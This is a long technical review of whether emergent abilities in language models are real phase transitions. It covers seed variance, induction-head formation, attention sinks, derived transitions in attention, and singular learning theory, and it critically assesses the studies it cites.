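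*Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak's 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts that gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump in scores but denies that all such jumps are mirages. As an athlete trains, the height they can jump grows gradually, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises steeply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long chain of reasoning that can fail at any step. We could predict the result by measuring each step, but we often don't know what the steps are before solving the task. This is a good argument that sudden jumps in scores matter and may be hard to predict. It doesn't support talk of a phase transition, because the athlete's underlying ability still improves gradually.

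Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that scoring doesn't produce every jump in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. At equal loss, models of different sizes did about equally well. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

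When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls predictably as models grow, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. This could produce curves like those Wei and colleagues plotted.

On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models assigned to the right option. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before the threshold. But assigning 25 per cent to each option on a four-option question scores 0.75 whichever option is right, and models above the loss threshold did no better than this. Assigning all the probability to one random option scores 1.5 on average, so a model can halve its Brier score just by spreading its probability evenly. Something similar may have happened with LaMDA, since Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score there.

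The cause of the threshold is unclear. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are simply harder. Another suggestion is that models have to learn the multiple-choice format before they can show what they know, but a reading test that Du and colleagues posed in a similar format improved from the start, and the maths problems aren't multiple choice.

A score that stays flat and then climbs gradually looks more like a second-order transition than a first-order one. But the curves for the three model sizes overlap, so the bend where the score starts to climb doesn't visibly sharpen as models grow. If model size plays the role of system size, this is evidence against a phase transition.

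More recent work supports parts of both positions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier studies that choosing the score carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity. They also report that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal abilities, even when nobody can predict those abilities. Jumps are only one kind of irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of 46 tasks. The other 28 included tasks where scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, or showed no trend.

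### Hundreds of training runs at each size

Studies of scale usually train one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the seed between runs of the same size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and hints marking the position of each digit. They were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

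At many model sizes, the runs' scores fell into a low group and a high group. As the models became wider or deeper, more runs landed in the high group. The most common score therefore jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually.

Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive sizes, and every run scores either 0 or 100. The average score across many runs rises in even steps. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 100, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

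Zhao and colleagues found such curves in a second task, counting from one number to another. Seed 93 gave a sharp jump, while seed 205 gave something close to a straight line. (Reusing a seed at a different size doesn't produce a related model, so each of these curves is in effect a series of independent draws.)

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously, so they are not an artefact of exact-match scoring. This account differs from both earlier ones. The ability appears at many sizes with varying probability, rather than at a critical size as Wei and colleagues describe. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sharp changes to the score, but models of the same size differ sharply here even under a continuous score.

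Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes to be the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a researcher who did only one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model needs to be.

Their evidence from larger models is less direct. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, one group of runs scored near zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around 25 per cent or higher. The main difference between the groups is therefore whether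 a model answers in the right format, not whether it knows the material. The runs also split into two groups when measured by loss, but this shows only that retraining a partly reset model can end in two ways, and learning from scratch may be different.

Two competing solutions are easier to see in an experiment on English grammar, in which models learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves the first auxiliary. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the two rules give different results. Training runs with three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored zero.

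In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although within any one run the ability appeared abruptly, together with particular attention patterns.

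Training settings can mislead in the same way as seeds. Lourie and colleagues tried many random settings and found that 7.9 per cent came close to the best possible loss for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 per cent for one with 134 million. A small model may therefore look incapable because nobody tuned it well.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance that a run succeeds separately from how well successful runs perform. In the counting task, widening the models lowered the average score over part of the range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

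### Two groups of scores and first-order transitions

The magnet from the first section also produces two groups near a first-order transition. At T = 0.5, with almost no outside field, a finite magnet has an average direction m of either about 0.96 or about −0.96. Changing the field smoothly shifts probability from one value to the other, much as changing model size does in the addition task.

In the magnet, however, this shift becomes narrower as the system grows. With a hundred small magnets, the chance that m is positive rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the field goes from about −0.006 to 0.006. With ten thousand, the range is a hundred times narrower, and in the limit of infinite size the shift is a jump. A comparable test for language models would vary the width while increasing something else, such as the amount of training data or the length of the problems. If the chance of success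 rose over a narrower range of widths with each increase, the case for a first-order transition would be much stronger. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test.

A small system can also produce two groups of outcomes. If we start the toy map from the first section at random points between −1.7 and 1.7, half the runs end at 1 and half at −1, even though the state is a single number. Training may work similarly, with the weights as the state and the seed determining both the starting point and the order of the data. The low and high scores would then come from different basins, and the sudden appearance of successful runs at three layers could be a bifurcation. One could test this by slightly disturbing the weights of a failed model, continuing to train it, and checking whether it still fails.

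### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling surprising scores "emergence". They argue that in complexity science, a property is emergent when a system's organisation allows a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system does. For example, engineers can use quantities such as pressure and mass to predict how water flows, without tracking molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. An unfinished program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the last control loop, but we wouldn't call its sudden success emergent.

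Some researchers contrast systems in which complex behaviour comes from simple interacting parts, such as atoms, with systems that absorb complex information from their surroundings, such as brains and language models. Training adjusts every weight individually, so a good score may only reflect what training put into the weights. Showing emergence in a language model would require looking inside it for a simpler structure that explains the behaviour.

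The comparison with physical phase transitions has also been questioned, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" covers billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of text. This objection seems too strong for experiments like the addition task, where the researchers varied only the model's width or only its depth.

Krakauer and colleagues come closest to an example when they discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and a board is a far simpler description than a list of weights. But another study claimed that this representation amounts to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model relies on the representation. The finding also didn't involve increasing the model's size.

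Their definition is useful for deciding whether "emergence" explains anything, but it doesn't settle what forecasters want to know, because a sudden dangerous ability is a concern whether or not anyone can describe its mechanism simply.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which does "more with less" by applying a few general ideas to many problems. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude much of human intelligence, because human experts mostly accumulate narrow patterns. Chess experts, for instance, largely lose their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. This is a fair challenge to the standard for intelligence, but it hardly affects the criterion for emergent abilities.

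Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose instead that behaviour is emergent only if the parts of a system together carry information about the outcome that is not available from any of them separately. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins tells us nothing about whether they match, but seeing both does. They count it as an advantage that this criterion doesn't depend on how a test is scored. But a circuit that compares two bits would meet it, so the criterion can't distinguish the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed from ordinary computation.

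Riedl and Rosas also use the language of attractors. In an experiment they describe, ten language-model agents each guessed a number, trying to make their sum match a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. When each agent was told to think about what the others might do, a measure of how well earlier guesses predict later ones rose sharply. Riedl and Rosas interpret this as a move from a chaotic regime into a "deep basin of attraction". A basin could make the guesses more predictable, but so could instructions that lead each agent to follow a steady rule. The checks they list don't include disturbing the guesses to see whether the group returns to its earlier pattern.

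## The sudden formation of induction heads in training

The curves in the previous section mostly compare separate models. Researchers can also examine checkpoints from a single model's training to find out what changed when an ability appeared. They have done this most thoroughly for a small circuit that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

### How the circuit works

Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys, and the tokenizer splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" appears again, "urs" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the training data. More generally, after A B … A, the model should predict B.

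Two attention heads in different layers do this. At every position, the first, a previous-token head, attends to the token just before and copies information about it into the current position. The position holding "urs" therefore also records that "D" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "D", the other head, the induction head, attends to earlier positions whose record matches the current token. It finds the match at "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

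The circuit normally needs two layers because a head computes where to attend by comparing the vectors at two positions. Without the first head, the vector at "urs" contains no information about "D".

The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can detect induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. They call this the prefix matching score.

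Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this description in two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99 per cent of the first head's contribution to the loss. A simple matching rule preserved about 65 per cent of the second head's contribution, and matching on two tokens instead of one raised that to about 75 per cent.

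### What appeared together

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, as its loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. Early in training, this difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

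Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss curve also had a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting "leys" when the Dursleys' name recurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then, and a rule that copies earlier text would make the same mistake.

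Olsson and colleagues called the event a "phase change" and compared it to ice melting.

### Small models and large ones

Coincidence in time doesn't show that induction heads cause the rise in in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector called a key at each earlier position. The researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

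They also removed heads from trained models. In small models without feedforward blocks, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads seemed to increase it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. The change of architecture is better evidence that forming the circuit produced the ability.

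Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion weights. The computation needed for a full set grows faster than model size, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much. The evidence for the larger models comes mostly from timing, which was also measured much more coarsely. The small models had 200 checkpoints, one about every 50 million tokens. The larger ones had 14 or 15, each after about twice as much training as the last. Most of the larger models had checkpoints near 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls in the window.

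Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence among 15 points is weak evidence. They also suggest a common cause, that the models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give some reason to take this seriously, because they attribute learning from examples in a prompt to heads other than induction heads.

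### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues tested what changes when an ability appears, using the ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes described in the previous section. One of their prompts counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the correct next token is "9". They recorded the first checkpoint at which each model made this its top prediction, and it varied widely between seeds. Within each run, the probability of "9" jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

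This jump may be less sharp than it looks. After the first 512 steps, Pythia's developers saved checkpoints only at every thousandth step. A thousand steps is about 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as long as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Plotting probability can also make steady progress look sudden. If the score of "9" rises steadily from 4 below that of its only likely alternative to 4 above, its probability goes from 2 to 98 per cent, with most of the rise in the middle.

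Baherwani and colleagues then ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. In the earlier model, they replaced a head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later model. This changes where the head attends, but not the information it copies or any of the model's weights. They ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer, then replaced the top 16 together. The earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. The top-ranked heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, both of which had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump.

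This is much stronger evidence than a steep curve, which shows only when a score changed, because the intervention identifies what the model was missing. If the ability had also depended on new feedforward computations, supplying only the attention patterns should have done little. The experiment also shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places.

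But Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, so some of the improvement may come from that selection. They also discarded heads whose attention to the first token was increasing. A stricter test would be to choose heads on one prompt and patch them on another. Some of the improvement would probably remain, because in the 410-million-weight models, the sets of heads chosen for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

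The method gave similar results for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives something. These are all simple tasks, and the models had fewer than a billion weights.

Results on an artificial task support the same explanation. Each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits, which the model had to learn. With eight relevant bits per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so most of the delay came from learning where to attend.

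### Attention sinks and the spacing of checkpoints

The heads that Baherwani and colleagues discarded were becoming attention sinks. A sink head gives most of its attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Because a head's attention weights must add up to one, this may let it do very little when it has nothing useful to copy.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether attention sinks and induction heads form in the same event. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. The table gives, in billions of training tokens, the first examined checkpoint at which each model had passed each milestone.

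| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three strong induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu's main finding is that, in the OLMo models, the appearance of three induction heads and the point when half of all heads have become sinks are 10 to 20 times apart in tokens. If we use the 10 per cent milestone instead, the gap in OLMoE is only a factor of two, and in Pythia the two events fall at the same checkpoint. The order is fairly clear in the OLMo models, but the size of the gap depends on the milestone. The figure of 20 billion tokens for OLMoE is an upper limit, since that was the earliest checkpoint available.

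Xu also reports that the share of sinks rises gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but goes through a "sharp phase transition" in OLMo, from 7 per cent of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70 per cent at 264 billion. Xu didn't examine any checkpoint between those two, so the rise could have taken 1 billion tokens or all 147 billion. Xu acknowledges that the true transition could be sharper or smoother.

The contrast in shape depends heavily on the logarithmic axis. OLMo's share of sinks rose by an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens over the gap. OLMoE's rose from 3.5 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42 per cent at 104 billion, or 0.46 points per billion. So OLMoE, the "gradual" model, rose slightly faster per token. It looks slower on a logarithmic axis because its rise came earlier, when the amount of training was doubling more quickly. Per doubling, OLMo gained about 54 points and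 OLMoE about 16.

Training can reasonably be plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis, since a change may depend on the amount of training added or on its proportion to the training that came before. But anyone who claims that one model changes sharply and another gradually should specify the axis, and the contrast should preferably hold on both.

More checkpoints might settle the matter for OLMo. The two checkpoints that Xu calls adjacent are 70,000 steps apart, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that OLMo's developers provide one every 1,000 steps. If so, there should be 69 others between those two.

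Xu attributes the different shapes to data and architecture. The three models show that the shape isn't universal, but with one run of each, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the seed.

### The ability outlasts the heads

Xu found that the heads making up the induction circuit change after it forms. In a simple account of a phase change, the circuit would form and then stay the same. Xu compared the heads that first passed the test for induction with those that passed it at the end. In each model, only about a third of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both.

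These circuits have very few heads, so a one-third overlap can mean different things. In OLMo, other heads joined the circuit and none dropped out. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads almost completely lost the induction pattern. When Xu removed individual heads, those that had turned into attention sinks no longer contributed to induction. But one of OLMoE's former induction heads had started attending to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The test for induction misses such heads, so the one-third overlap may underestimate how stable the circuit is.

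Which heads become induction heads seems to depend largely on chance. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared models trained with three different seeds. Twelve heads became induction heads in at least one of the models, but none did in all three. When the three runs started from layers already trained on English, the same three heads became induction heads every time.

Training reliably reaches weights that can do induction, but not a particular arrangement of heads. This is consistent with an attractor defined by what the model can do, but doesn't show that one exists. A direct test would be to damage the circuit partway through training, resume training, and check whether the ability returns faster than it first formed or whether the model simply learns it again from the same data.

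### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences used in each update) and context lengths. They added six Pythia models, making 35 in all, and fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent. But each update then uses twice as much text, so the total number of tokens rises by about 55 per cent.

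For Pythia, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Xu's main timeline places induction heads in Pythia 1B at 6 billion tokens, but it has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. In a separate check at 2.1 billion, Xu found a head well above the threshold for induction. At 1.1 billion, the head that is strongest in the finished model was only beginning to show the induction pattern. These measurements fit the formula quite well, and the 6 billion figure seems to come mainly from the choice of checkpoints.

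Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. The correlation is partly automatic, because both counts multiply a number of updates by the same batch size and context length. For models left out of the fit, the formula explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in the number of updates in most cases, which is a better guide to its accuracy.

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, and that timing varied little across three seeds. This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that abilities appear at random times and earlier in larger models, probably because the two groups measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the best induction head in the model, whereas answering a particular prompt correctly takes several heads working together. The first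 head may form at a predictable time even if the rest of the circuit does not.

The training text determines whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token recurs after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary between forming induction heads and not forming them was roughly

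reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If a token recurs in this way at 1 per cent of positions, B has to follow about 89 per cent of the time, but if it recurs at 10 per cent of positions, 37 per cent is enough. This makes sense because copying the earlier continuation helps only if the text often repeats it.

No particular batch of data seems to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly through training. Masking 95 per cent of these examples in the window where the heads normally form did not stop the heads from developing. The paper concludes that the change happens once the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. That threshold can't be fixed, however, because it depends on the batch size.

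### Phase change or phase transition

If nothing special happens in the data, the abruptness must come from how training responds to it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model's accuracy on a small artificial task with two possible answers stayed near 50 per cent for a while, then suddenly rose to 99.99 per cent as induction circuits formed. The paper suggests the model may have been near a saddle point, a resting point that attracts along some directions and repels along others.

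The toy map from the first section behaves similarly near its unstable resting point at zero. If we start it at 0.0001, it is still below 0.1 after 17 steps, but eight steps later it is above 0.99. Growth by a constant factor looks like a plateau while the quantity is tiny, and then like a jump.

A plateau followed by a jump doesn't require many interacting parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the training of a small transformer, three of which make up the induction head. When only those three could change, the head still emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner, so the jump doesn't depend on a large-system limit. Theorists have also derived similar jumps for simplified models of copying attention.

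Olsson and colleagues' "phase change" is a good name for how induction heads form. The change is abrupt compared with the length of training, it recurs across models, and in small models researchers know which circuit forms and what it does. Most uses of dynamical-systems language in the earlier sections have far less support. The change still doesn't meet the first section's requirements for a "phase transition", because it is an event in training time and researchers haven't established that it sharpens with system size. The amount of in-context learning it produces is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights.

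Sequence length is the most promising candidate for system size. In another artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that longer sequences gave longer plateaus and more abrupt drops in loss, and that with long enough sequences the model made no progress within 10,000 steps. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed more steeply with longer contexts. But they attribute this to longer contexts containing more repeated pairs, because induction heads also formed less steeply when they reduced repetition in the text at a fixed context length.

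The boundary in frequency and reliability would be a better place to look for a phase transition, since both are real control parameters and the prefix matching score could serve as the order parameter. At a frequency of 10 per cent, the fitted score rises smoothly from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum as reliability increases from about 0.25 to 0.56, which is a rather broad range. All 60 models were small, with two layers and a context of 64 tokens. Repeating the experiment with larger models, longer contexts and longer training would show whether that range narrows.

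## Phase transitions derived for small networks

If a network is simple enough, theorists can derive a phase transition from its equations instead of inferring one from a curve. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Phase Transitions in Attention* for the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. Their control parameter is the number of training examples, P. Each value of P gives a separately trained network, so their results describe how networks trained on different numbers of examples differ. In real language models, however, induction heads appear suddenly during a single training run.

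### A network that learns to copy

The network has one layer with one attention head. It receives 25 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of five, and at each position it has to output the previous token.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. This distribution, the posterior, favours settings that fit the training data and settings with small weights. Lavie and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the settings that produce each attention pattern. The negative logarithm of that total plays the role of energy in the magnet, so the most probable pattern is at the lowest point of the resulting landscape.

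An attention pattern for 25 tokens is a table of 625 numbers, but the symmetry of the task reduces it to two order parameters. One measures pooling, where each position attends equally to the whole sequence. The other measures copying, where each position attends to the previous position.

In standard softmax attention, a position's attention weights are positive and add up to one. A head that has learned nothing therefore pools, giving each of the 25 positions 4 per cent of the attention. The landscape has one minimum near pooling and another near copying. With few examples, the pooling minimum is deeper because copying needs larger weights. More examples deepen the copying minimum, and at about 300 examples the two are equally deep. Beyond that, copying is the most probable pattern, so the order parameter jumps in a first-order transition.

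A simple function shows how this works. Let the height of the landscape be

s(m) = rm² − 2m⁴ + m⁶.

At r = 1.1, there are minima at 0 and near ±0.97, and the one at 0 is deeper by about 0.10. At r = 1, all three are equally deep. At r = 0.9, the outer two are deeper by about 0.10. The lowest point has jumped from 0 to about ±1.02, although 0 remains a local minimum until r falls to 0.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so attention weights can be zero or negative. Reversing the sign of the whole pattern makes no difference, because the output weights can reverse it back. The magnet without an outside field has the same symmetry between up and down, and here too the theory gives a second-order transition. Below about 23 examples, the most probable pattern is no attention at all. Above that, pooling grows continuously from zero. (Elsewhere the paper puts this transition near 100 examples,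 but it also reports that attention departs from zero at about 20, so 23 is probably right.)

At around 320 examples, copying begins to replace pooling, but this is only a crossover. The two order parameters are weakly coupled, so once some pooling appears, a little copying appears too. Pooling acts on copying as an outside field acts on the magnet, and even a weak field removes the critical point. In a simplified model with the coupling set to zero, Lavie and colleagues find that two separate transitions are possible.

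### What goes to infinity

In the theory, the probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−Λs), where s is the height of the landscape at that pattern and Λ = χL. L is the length of the sequence, and χ is a factor that scales down the noise and the expected size of the weights. The experiments used L = 25 and χ = 30, so Λ was 750. At that value, a minimum that is deeper than another by 0.01 is about 1,800 times as probable. At Λ = 75, it would be only about twice as probable. The switch between minima is smooth for any finite Λ and becomes a jump, as a phase transition requires, only as Λ goes to infinity.

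The derivation also takes the length of the network's internal vectors to infinity (the experiments used 10,000 numbers per vector), and then takes a second limit in which L and the noise grow together. It replaces the actual training examples with an average over all possible ones, so P determines only how much the data count relative to the preference for small weights.

χ is a less convincing system size than L. Raising χ amounts to removing noise from training, and without noise even a system described by one number will jump when one of its minima becomes deeper than another. L is a better candidate because it counts interacting parts. Lavie and colleagues confirmed that the critical number of examples changes with L and with vocabulary size as predicted, but they don't report whether the jump itself gets steeper as L grows.

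### Checks with trained networks

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 values of P. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and then Langevin sampling, which adds noise so that the weights eventually follow the posterior distribution. Both methods gave order parameters close to the predictions, except that the sampled networks with linear attention fluctuated widely near the crossover.

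The sampling is a less independent check than it seems, because every run started from weights found by Adam. The starting point makes no difference if the sampler runs long enough, but near a first-order transition it has to cross a barrier between the two minima, which may take far longer than any of the runs lasted.

With linear attention, some of the Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues left them out of the reported results. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the theory, so this is a reasonable way to test which pattern is preferred. But because some runs get stuck, the theory doesn't predict what any one run will do.

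With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the deeper minimum. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because just above 300 examples the pooling minimum still exists, and a network that starts out pooling could easily stay there. One could test directly for two minima by taking a network that has learned to copy, training it further on only 250 examples, and checking whether it still copies.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying under softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This seems too strong, since their own formula gives the critical number of examples in advance. The conclusion also concerns networks trained on different amounts of data, so we can't infer from it whether someone monitoring a single training run would get a warning.

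*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes an induction head that forms in two stages, which take times proportional to L and L². Lavie and colleagues note that such results can't be used to tell a phase transition from a crossover, because both can have sharply defined timescales. For example, water in a kettle takes a predictable time to reach 60 degrees, even though it doesn't change abruptly at that temperature.

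### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers many more kinds of model but gives less detail about each. It describes a solution by its loss and its learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss.

Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is w². If we tolerate a loss of up to 0.0001, w can lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10. In general, the volume of weights within the tolerance is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

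In a model with many weights, a direction in which the loss doesn't change at all adds nothing to λ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of the loss (u + v)², which has two weights but a λ of 1/2, because a change in v can cancel any change in u. A low λ thus means that the data leave much of the model free to vary, and researchers treat λ as a measure of a solution's complexity.

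In this field's papers, "basin" often means a region of low loss around a solution. Such a region need not be a basin of attraction, since λ measures volume and doesn't describe where training goes.

For n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0 and λ = 20.

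| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 138.2 |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 184.2 |
| 14,360 | 191.5 | 191.4 |
| 20,000 | 249.5 | 198.1 |

The learner switches to the complex solution at about 14,000 examples. The switch is steep but smooth: the probability of the complex solution rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 490 examples, or 3.4 per cent of the total. If both solutions had ten times the λ, the switch would come at about 182,000 examples and again take about 480, or 0.3 per cent of the total. So this can be a first-order transition if the complexity of the solutions is treated as the system size. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could shift the switch.

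### Testing the trade-off

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for such a switch in two-layer transformers. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden linear rule drawn from a fixed set of M rules, and the model had to apply that rule to new inputs. The model could either memorise the M rules or use ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule but is less accurate on those M.

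When M was between 16 and 128, the models first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorised rules. With very few rules they memorised directly, and with 362 or more they moved to ridge regression and stayed there. The estimated λ of the memorising solution rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where models began to approach ridge regression first, as the trade-off predicts.

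Two results fit less well. The λ estimates stopped rising once M exceeded 32, although storing more rules should take more complexity. The formula also implies that memorising should always replace ridge regression eventually, because it has the lower loss, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient training.

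### Stages in small transformers

Other researchers use λ to divide training into stages. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked it in small language models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in their work, changes in the λ curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities and helped show when certain circuits began to form. Carroll and colleagues mention induction circuits among the structures this approach can detect.

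In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) followed a one-layer model with two attention heads as it learned to sort lists of ten numbers. At first the loss fell quickly and λ rose. Both then levelled off, while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, and both the loss and λ fell. This last change happened even without weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights and may encourage simple solutions.

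The trade-off in the formula doesn't explain the last stage. If dividing the numbers lowers both the loss and λ, a Bayesian learner would favor it at any number of examples. The overlapping arrangement must have come first for some other reason, perhaps because training can find it more easily.

The trade-off appears more clearly in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. An agent in a small grid had to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, there was a sharp fall in regret (how much less reward the agent earned than the best possible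 policy would) and a sharp rise in estimated λ.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

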